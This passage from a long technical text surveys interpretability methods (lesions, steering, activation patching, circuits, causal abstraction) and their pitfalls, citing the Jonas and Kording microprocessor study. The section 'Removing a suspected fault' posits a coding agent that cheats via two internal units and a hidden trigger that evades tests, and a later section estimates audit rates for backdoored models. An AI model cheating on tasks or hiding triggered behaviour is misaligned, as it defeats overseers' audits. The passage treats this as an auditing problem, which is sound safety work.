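Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which no part takes over from another. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found that one or two units in each model carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose on those core units and measured what other units contributed. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 followed a straight line:

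contribution = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 units. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights because they work against the core. Take a unit with own = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model, where λ = 1, it contributes −1 and opposes the verdict. If an ablation reduces λ to 0, it contributes +1. A researcher who compared only those two runs would think the unit had changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation, although it had followed the same rule in both.

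The researchers could partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights before running any lesion, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. This supports the idea that the opposition is already present before the lesion. However, they had selected units whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the result of 68 out of 81 does not show how common counterweights are in general. In an older circuit in GPT-2 Small, three of the ten components that the method could reach did not follow the rule.

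Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that models for tables of data recover after losing a layer, though one of them, TabPFN, typically did not recover from losing an early one.

A weak lesion effect is poor evidence that a part is unimportant. If the bank neutralised its model's direction for ethnicity and the decisions hardly changed, later layers might have compensated, perhaps by using the applicant's postcode. Measuring the direct effect as well would show whether the direction contributed to decisions before the bank neutralised it.

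### Lesioned language models and aphasia

Neurologists have linked the location of brain damage to particular language problems for more than a century. Three studies from 2026 tried to apply that knowledge to language models and reached different conclusions.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 410 stroke patients with aphasia. Of these, 214 had complete enough transcripts and scans for a picture-naming test, and 184 for a sentence-completion test. The researchers sorted wrong answers into types, such as semantic errors ("goat" for "sheep") and phonemic errors ("sheeb"). For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted an equation that used a patient's mix of errors to predict the amount of damage. On patients left out of the fitting, the best equation explained 26% of the variation in damage.

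The researchers next damaged a model with 13 billion parameters that accepts images and text. Rather than removing weights, they multiplied some of those in one layer by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise, and varied the layer, the share of weights changed and the amount of noise. They gave the damaged model the same tests and used the equations to predict a brain lesion from its mix of errors. They then compared the prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The prediction matched this average better than it matched the average for five random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion, where chance would give 50%. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

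The researchers propose human lesions as an external ground truth for research on language models. But all the brain data in the comparison came from patients. The equations that predict lesions from errors were fitted to patient data, including data from the five matched patients. If the model's errors resemble those of some patients, the predicted lesion will tend to resemble those patients' lesions, whatever goes on inside the model. Made-up error profiles in the human range might have done just as well, and testing them would be a useful control. Fridriksson and colleagues accept that the patient data may explain their finding that semantic and phonemic errors map to different pathways in the brain. They also note that matching behaviour doesn't imply matching organisation. Two of them have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method.

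Roll and colleagues found much less resemblance to human aphasia. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in single components of five models with about a billion parameters each, and collected 112,426 outputs. They scored these with a test for text-only systems that *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) introduced, because clinical tests also rely on speech and pictures. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of 6,000 samples from people with and without aphasia, and in 14.4% of the models' outputs. Repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' outputs. In a subset labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

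The measurements explain part of the disagreement. On sentence completion, Fridriksson and colleagues recorded only the first word of each answer, so they could not have distinguished a model stuck in a loop from one that gave a single wrong word. Roll and colleagues did find that damaging attention and damaging MLP layers produced different mixtures of symptoms, though the difference was a few percentage points. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from one layer produced no detectable symptoms, which is consistent with larger models compensating more.

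The third study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), searched for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several kinds of aphasia and "model scrambles" (machine failures such as stray brackets). They asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. In each model, they ranked the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, by how far removing each head alone moved the answer towards the target aphasia. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, then put back any head whose removal wasn't necessary.

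The search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat told a story in broken language resembling Broca's aphasia, but still answered that it knew the story. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. The researchers conclude that language functions are separable but densely entangled.

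The evidence is stronger for entanglement than for separation. On prompts the search had not used, the damaged models' language was still worse than normal, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had evidently found heads whose loss produced a Broca-like answer to one question, much as an overfitted probe learns its training examples. Researchers who lesion a network to locate a function should therefore test the lesion on new inputs before naming the part.

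### Steering as stimulation

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed weak currents through small clusters of cells in the visual cortex of monkeys that were judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys then more often reported the direction to which those cells responded most strongly. This was evidence that the cells' activity could influence a judgement, which recordings could not have shown.

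In a network, steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to find v is difference in means, which also serves as a probe. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* gave each model transcripts of people with and without aphasia as if they were its own answers. The direction for Broca's aphasia came from comparing transcripts of people who had that condition with those of healthy speakers. The researchers tried eight layers and eight strengths, and kept the weakest setting that produced the intended type of answer.

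Steering carried over to new prompts far better than lesions did. Two experts labelled answers to prompts that had not been used to choose the setting. At least one expert recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, and in 13 of 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's. The steering directions for the two types were nonetheless very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Most of each direction represented aphasic speech in general, and a small part distinguished the two types.

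Changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction at one strength is weak evidence that the direction carries the property, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what the model writes. A dose-response test adds the direction at many strengths and measures the behaviour at each. If the direction carries the property, the effect should grow smoothly from small doses and reverse when α is negative, and random directions of the same length should have much less effect. Ahmad and colleagues' experiments with core units are an example of a good result. They fitted straight lines to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, which predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Beyond −1, the responses flattened out.

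Adding a large vector to a network's activations can mislead investigators because it shrinks the original content's share of what the next layer receives. The strengths in the aphasia study ran from 0.1 to 4 times the typical length of the activations. If the activations have length 10 and the investigator adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to them, the sum has length √(10² + 40²), or about 41. Most layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it, and if that length is 10, the original content shrinks from 10 to about 2.4. The model may then behave oddly because it has lost most of the information about the prompt, rather than because of what the added direction represents. At a strength of 0.1, the original content would keep more than 99% of its length. Electrical stimulation of a brain has a similar problem, since a strong current makes many cells fire together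 in a pattern that may never occur naturally.

Weak steering often has too little effect to measure, however, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, all except GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, these contributions partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They suggest that steering has to be so strong because the next layer removes part of whatever the investigator adds.

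Even a clean dose-response curve only shows that the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. The model may normally produce it by another route, just as smoke usually sets off a smoke alarm even though the test button can too. To test whether the model normally uses the direction, an investigator can check that it reaches similar strengths when the behaviour occurs naturally, and that removing it in those cases stops the behaviour.

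### Removing a suspected fault

A lesion experiment can support a statement such as "Replacing the ethnicity direction in layer 20 with its mean changed 4% of decisions on 10,000 past applications". A bank that forbids the use of ethnicity would then have a reason to reject the model, unless the direction also carried permitted information, such as income. A result of 0% would be much weaker evidence that the model ignores ethnicity, because other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for the change.

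Removing a part also doesn't reveal what it is for. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose removal stopped a microprocessor from running one game but not others, although no transistor's function was to run that game. A lesion is more informative if the investigator predicts an effect that mere damage would not cause. Lindsay gives the example of a network that classifies digits in noisy images. If an analysis has correctly identified the activity that represents the noise, removing that activity should make the network more accurate.

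Removing the part of a network responsible for a fault can make the fault disappear from tests without eliminating it from the network. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) recommends this repair because it requires no retraining. Suppose a coding agent cheats whenever either of two units, A or B, is active. A is active on tasks in Python and Java, and B only on tasks in Java. A developer who removes A and tests the agent only on Python will see no cheating, but the agent will still cheat in Java because B is active there.

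Removal can also replace one fault with another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested whether steering could cure the models it had lesioned. Removing the direction for the relevant type of aphasia stopped the aphasic answers in 53 of 54 cases, but in 52 of those 53 the new answer was a model scramble. Removing a random direction stopped the aphasic answers almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases. A test that checked only for the original symptom would have passed nearly all of these models.

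A developer should therefore check that the agent still does its ordinary work, test it on new kinds of task, and compare the repair with removing random parts of similar size. Even then, if the cheating depended on a hidden trigger that no test contained, the results would look the same whether the developer had removed the right unit or the wrong one.

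## Tracing a circuit and testing it

A lesion can show that a behaviour depends on some part of a network, but not where that part gets its information or how later parts use its output. To explain the whole computation, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of units or larger components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour from input to output. They trace circuits mostly by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

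### Activation patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, the clean input, and stores the activations. The investigator then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, the corrupted input, but replaces the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer, with the stored one and computes all later layers with that change in place. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark.

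A recovery score measures how far the answer moves. Let the margin be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose it is 4.0 on the clean input, −2.0 on the corrupted input and 2.5 after patching. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. Repeating the procedure for every layer and word maps where the relevant information is at each stage.

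The map depends on the corrupted input. Both sentences here ask for a city, so the parts that represent "the answer is a city" have much the same activations in both runs, and patching cannot reveal them. The map also depends on the direction of copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the network needs the clean one. For example, a network might output the larger of two identical units, both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run restores the output completely, but copying one corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other unit is still at 1.

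### A circuit in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues later used. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right ending is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

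The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes only what one head sends to particular later components. They replaced this signal with the one the head produced for the same sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. A large fall in the margin meant the path mattered. After finding the heads that directly affected the output, they searched for the heads that affected those, and so on towards the input.

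The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information from the word after the first "John", which a previous token head has already marked as following "John". At the last word of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this position to three name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

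Each step has its own evidence. To check that name movers copy, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check that the early heads pass on a position rather than a name, they patched in activations from sentences where the first "John" had moved. This lowered the margin at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

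Two further classes of heads were unexpected. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right name, which may keep the model from being overconfident. When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by just 5% because eight backup name movers, which had not been important before, took over the copying. This was an early example of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues later called the Hydra effect.

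### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by running it alone, with every other head fixed at its average activation on the three-name sentences. They then scored it on three criteria. In the definitions below, M is the model, C is the circuit, F is the average margin, and C∖K is the circuit without the set of heads K.

| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
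|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| should be small | 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| should be small for every K | Up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head, removing it should change F(C∖K) for some K | Every head changed it by at least 1% of the full margin |

Faithfulness is a weaker test than its name suggests because it compares averages. A circuit whose margin was 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the rest would get a perfect score. The researchers also left all the MLP layers running. Removing all the MLP layers after the first together stopped the model from doing the task, so the 26 heads are not the entire mechanism.

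A completeness test checks whether a circuit leaves out routes that the model can use. Suppose the bank's lending model can approve an applicant on income alone or postcode alone. A circuit containing only the income route would be perfectly faithful on applicants who qualify by both. Removing that route from the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the model can still approve these applicants by postcode after the circuit has stopped working.

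26 heads have too many possible sets K to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a step-by-step search to make the score as bad as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave small differences. The search found sets with a difference of 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin, and most of these sets had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model does on this task.

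The definitions also have loopholes. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, and that a circuit and a smaller circuit inside it can both pass all three tests.

The circuit was more successful at predicting a failure. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that somebody could have found this failure without the circuit. The result still supports the circuit more strongly than the 87% does, because the prediction could have been wrong and concerned sentences they had not used to find the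 circuit.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for one sentence pattern largely by hand. In 2025 Anthropic automated much of this work with attribution graphs, which describe the computation behind a single answer. The method uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output using a few active features.

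For a given prompt, the researchers build a replacement network in which these features stand in for the MLP layers. They hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever the features miss something, so the replacement gives the model's exact output on that prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

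contribution = activation of the source feature × weight of the connection

A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The software calculates all these contributions and deletes the ones that matter least for the answer. A person then groups similar features and labels the groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers tested this explanation on the real one. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

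The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are therefore not typical. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph also cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In the GPT-2 circuit, the decisive step is that name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", and such a graph would leave that step unexplained.

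### Causal abstraction

Tracing a circuit identifies which parts of a network matter, but explaining the mechanism also requires working out what each part computes. Causal abstraction tests such an explanation by making the same change in the network and in a proposed algorithm, then comparing the results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory and proposes it as a common language to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. Others have used the framework to analyse weather patterns and human brains.

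For the largest-of-four task, one proposed algorithm finds the larger of the first two numbers, L, then the larger of the last two, R, and returns the larger of L and R. To test whether the network works this way, the investigator picks a part of it that is thought to hold L and uses two input lists, a base of (5, 9, 20, 3) and a source of (40, 12, 7, 8). In the algorithm, replacing the base's L (9) with the source's L (40) changes the answer from 20 to 40. The investigator makes the same change in the network by copying the chosen part's activation from the source run into the base run. If the network also answers 40, it agrees with the algorithm on this trial.

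One such trial would not distinguish L from the source's overall answer, because both are 40. A source of (12, 2, 50, 6) would distinguish them. Its L is 12, so the algorithm still answers 20, whereas a part that held the overall answer would push the network towards 50. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials, over many pairs of lists, on which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 100% means that the algorithm correctly describes the network under the swaps the investigator tried.

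L may lie along directions in activation space instead of in particular units. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions by training a rotation of the activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. The training aims to make the network's output after swaps along some of the rotated axes match the algorithm's output as often as possible.

The rotation is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm can be made to fit the network. They also showed that the choice of map can change the conclusion, using a small network that had to judge whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, with the inputs equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, agreement with the proposed algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are hard to find there. Agreement was nearly perfect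 in every layer when the maps were non-linear.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. However, their learned maps scored well on new inputs even in untrained networks, so testing on held-out inputs is not enough. Comparing scores at different stages of training may be more informative. In a language model with 410 million parameters, their most flexible map matched the algorithm at every stage, including before any training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores improved roughly as the model learned the task. A simple map that works after training but not before is therefore better evidence than a high score alone.

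Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. If a part is supposed to hold only L, its activation on (5, 9, 20, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (9, 1, 60, 44), since L is 9 in both. The investigator makes these replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much of the network's performance survives. A large loss means the explanation left out something that matters. An explanation that treats every detail as relevant permits no replacements and passes automatically, so a good score means little unless the explanation is also simple.

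### Dormant pathways

Searching for the direction with the largest effect can turn up one that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. The base run, with x = 1, has activations (1, 0, 1), and the source run, with x = 5, has activations (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ along that direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x itself had been changed to 5. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that h₁ and h₂ represent the number.

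The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction representing which name came first, once in an MLP layer that the known circuit does not use and once in the residual stream. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| Copied from the other run | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
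|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part corresponds to h₁. The MLP layer has 3,072 units but its output has only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions cannot affect anything later. Removing the disconnected part from the learned direction eliminated most of the effect.

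Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, even the h₃ direction has a part that cannot affect the output. If an investigator removes that part and patches along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, although h₃ is the unit that carries the number. They also regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because their own work on the language model Alpaca reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently shifts half the margin matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

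Wu and colleagues seem right that the disconnected part proves little by itself. Comparing the direction's effect with that of the whole component is more useful. In the MLP layer, copying the whole activation did not move the answer towards the other name, so the learned direction shows what the layer can be made to do, not what it normally does. But this comparison isn't conclusive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as real, also had a larger effect than copying the whole state. Makelov and colleagues base their support for that direction on further experiments and on its place in the known circuit, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

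### Finding a fact and editing it

If a circuit shows where a network stores something, editing the network there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it could reproduce. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with random noise. In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

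Next they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

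This does not mean that the tracing results were wrong. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so it could evidently override a fact almost anywhere, whether or not the fact was stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, which suggests that it can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. Causal tracing also differs from editing in that it measures how well a layer's activations restore a true answer. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, the tracing results did predict editing success, although the choice of layer still predicted it better.

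Location may matter more for edits that have to last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look a fact up from the parts that later extract it for the answer. It argues that causal tracing and similar methods tend to select the extracting parts, and that editing the lookup parts gives more robust results. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is right. The same edit should also fail, or work less well, in places where the information would be absent if the circuit were right.

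### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may have rivals. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. Six parts feed the output:

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

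The first part alone computes the same answer as the whole network. The second and fourth parts together also compute it, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits are correct on all four possible inputs, and neither works if any of its parts is removed.

If x₁ were an applicant's ethnicity, the bank would accept the circuit that ignores it and reject the one that uses it, but could not use faithfulness to decide which to believe. The bank could still check a rule about which decisions the model makes, because changing x₁ never changes the output, but it might not be able to check a rule about how the model makes them.

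Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched for such rivals in networks small enough to list every candidate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal-abstraction test, and these numbers grew dramatically as the networks got larger.

Studies of larger models disagree about how serious this is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the input text while keeping the task the same, in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The discovery method returned different circuits that were functionally interchangeable. The study compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analysis choices that a researcher could reasonably defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable.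 Both results can be true, since changing the input text and changing the method may expose different kinds of variation. The second result is more worrying for an auditor, because two competent teams could give different explanations of the same model.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two ablation methods, zeroing the units and replacing their values with those from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same units, so part of the disagreement between circuits may come from the choice of ablation.

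Researchers therefore need some way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring those that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation with a special exception for each awkward case would score badly, because every exception adds complexity. This scoring can favour the one-part circuit over the two-part circuit in the example above, but it cannot show that the network relies on the simpler one, since training does not necessarily produce the simplest mechanism.

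### The cost of searching

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to test. Theory suggests that clever search methods cannot always avoid this problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They proved that many are intractable, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false. Several remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do.

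Neuroscience has the same difficulty. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the smallest set of neurons that can still produce a behaviour when all the others are silent. Finding that set is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Finding a set within a certain factor of the smallest size is also PSPACE-hard, where the factor grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

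These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, but a quick search still gives no general assurance of having found the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest, feasible goals, such as finding a circuit with at least one part whose removal would break it. An investigator can order all the heads, test whether the first half works alone, and keep halving the range until adding one particular head turns a failing circuit into a working one. For 144 heads, this takes about eight tests.

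A stricter requirement is that removing any single part must break the circuit. Checking this can take on the order of 144², or about 20,000, tests, and a circuit that passes can still contain unnecessary parts. In Hadad and colleagues' example, the first three parts compute x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both the second and third does not. Each test also covers only the inputs that the investigator ran, unless a verifier proves that the circuit and the network agree over a whole region of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues have done for some image networks.

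## Trying the methods on systems with known answers

Nobody has a known correct answer to check the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small against, so researchers can only test whether the circuit predicts what the network does next. To learn how often a method gives the right answer, they have to try it on systems they already understand.

A method can miss a real fault or report one that isn't there, and the rates of both errors matter. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of model contain a hidden trigger, and an audit finds half of the triggers and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 50 of the 100 with triggers and 90 of the 900 without, so only 36% of its alarms are real. Of the 860 models that pass, 50 have a trigger, so passing the audit lowers the chance of a trigger only from 10% to 5.8%. If the audit found 95% of triggers with the same false alarm rate, the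 chance would fall to 0.6%.

Auditors cannot measure these rates on the model they are auditing. They need negative controls, which are systems with nothing to find, and positive controls, which are systems with something to find that is already known.

### A radio and a microprocessor

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) follows a mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik imagines cell biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music. They buy a supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a long metal rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that need a graphite object instead. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines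 which of the two a radio needs.

With a full catalogue of parts, the biologists can replace one that has visibly burnt out. They are stuck if every part is intact but badly tuned, because the tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. A fault in a trained network is more like bad tuning, since every unit works and the problem is in the values of the weights. Lazebnik blamed the biologists' diagrams, in which arrows join named boxes without quantities. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so a trained reader can calculate from it.

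*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a similar investigation of a desktop computer. One team measures the heat from 25 working computers and 25 with broken disk controllers, and learns to diagnose the fault without knowing how a computer works. Detecting a fault may therefore take less understanding than explaining one, but the team first needed 25 computers known to have the fault.

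Jonas and Kording ran the experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and in early games consoles. Enthusiasts had dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on that wiring runs the original games and records the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

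They also knew what a good description of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the adder that sums them. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. They wanted to see whether standard analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

For the lesions, they held one transistor at a time permanently on and recorded whether each game drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 kept no game from starting, 1,560 kept all three from starting, 200 kept two from starting, and 186 kept only one from starting. Some of the 186 transistors seem specific to Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and testing other games would probably give a different list of game-specific transistors.

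The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. A lesion that spoiled the score ten minutes into a game would have counted as harmless. Holding a transistor on is only one way to disable it, and holding it off might have stopped different games. Similarly, setting a neural network unit to zero can give different results from setting it to its mean.

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switches from off to on as nerve impulses and compared their rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a neat single peak. None of the five that the paper shows is directly involved in setting brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game, which would affect both the picture and the transistors.

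They then averaged the switching over patches of the chip, as a brain scanner or a large electrode averages over many cells. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions, and their mix of frequencies resembled the brain's. These rhythms were by-products that revealed little about the flow of information on the chip, though neuroscientists often treat such rhythms in the brain as clues to how regions compute and communicate.

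The same averages went into an analysis of Granger causality, which tests whether a signal can be forecast better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. The analysis correctly found that the instruction decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told the correct findings from the wrong ones.

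The last method used every transistor at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table X by a product of two smaller ones,

X ≈ WH

with no negative entries in W or H. Here X held the activity of each transistor over time, and the method rewrote it as a mixture of six patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most readable results, and they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they say almost nothing about how the chip computes. Somebody studying a brain would not have a list of 25 known signals to compare with either.

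### Objections to the chip as a test

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains are highly redundant, so other circuits can take over when one fails, and their responses vary from one occasion to the next. Learning also changes a brain's connections, whereas a chip runs any program on the same hardware. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for studying one to work on the other. The neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Christof Koch were more sympathetic. Zador thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed, and Koch welcomed its "message of humility".

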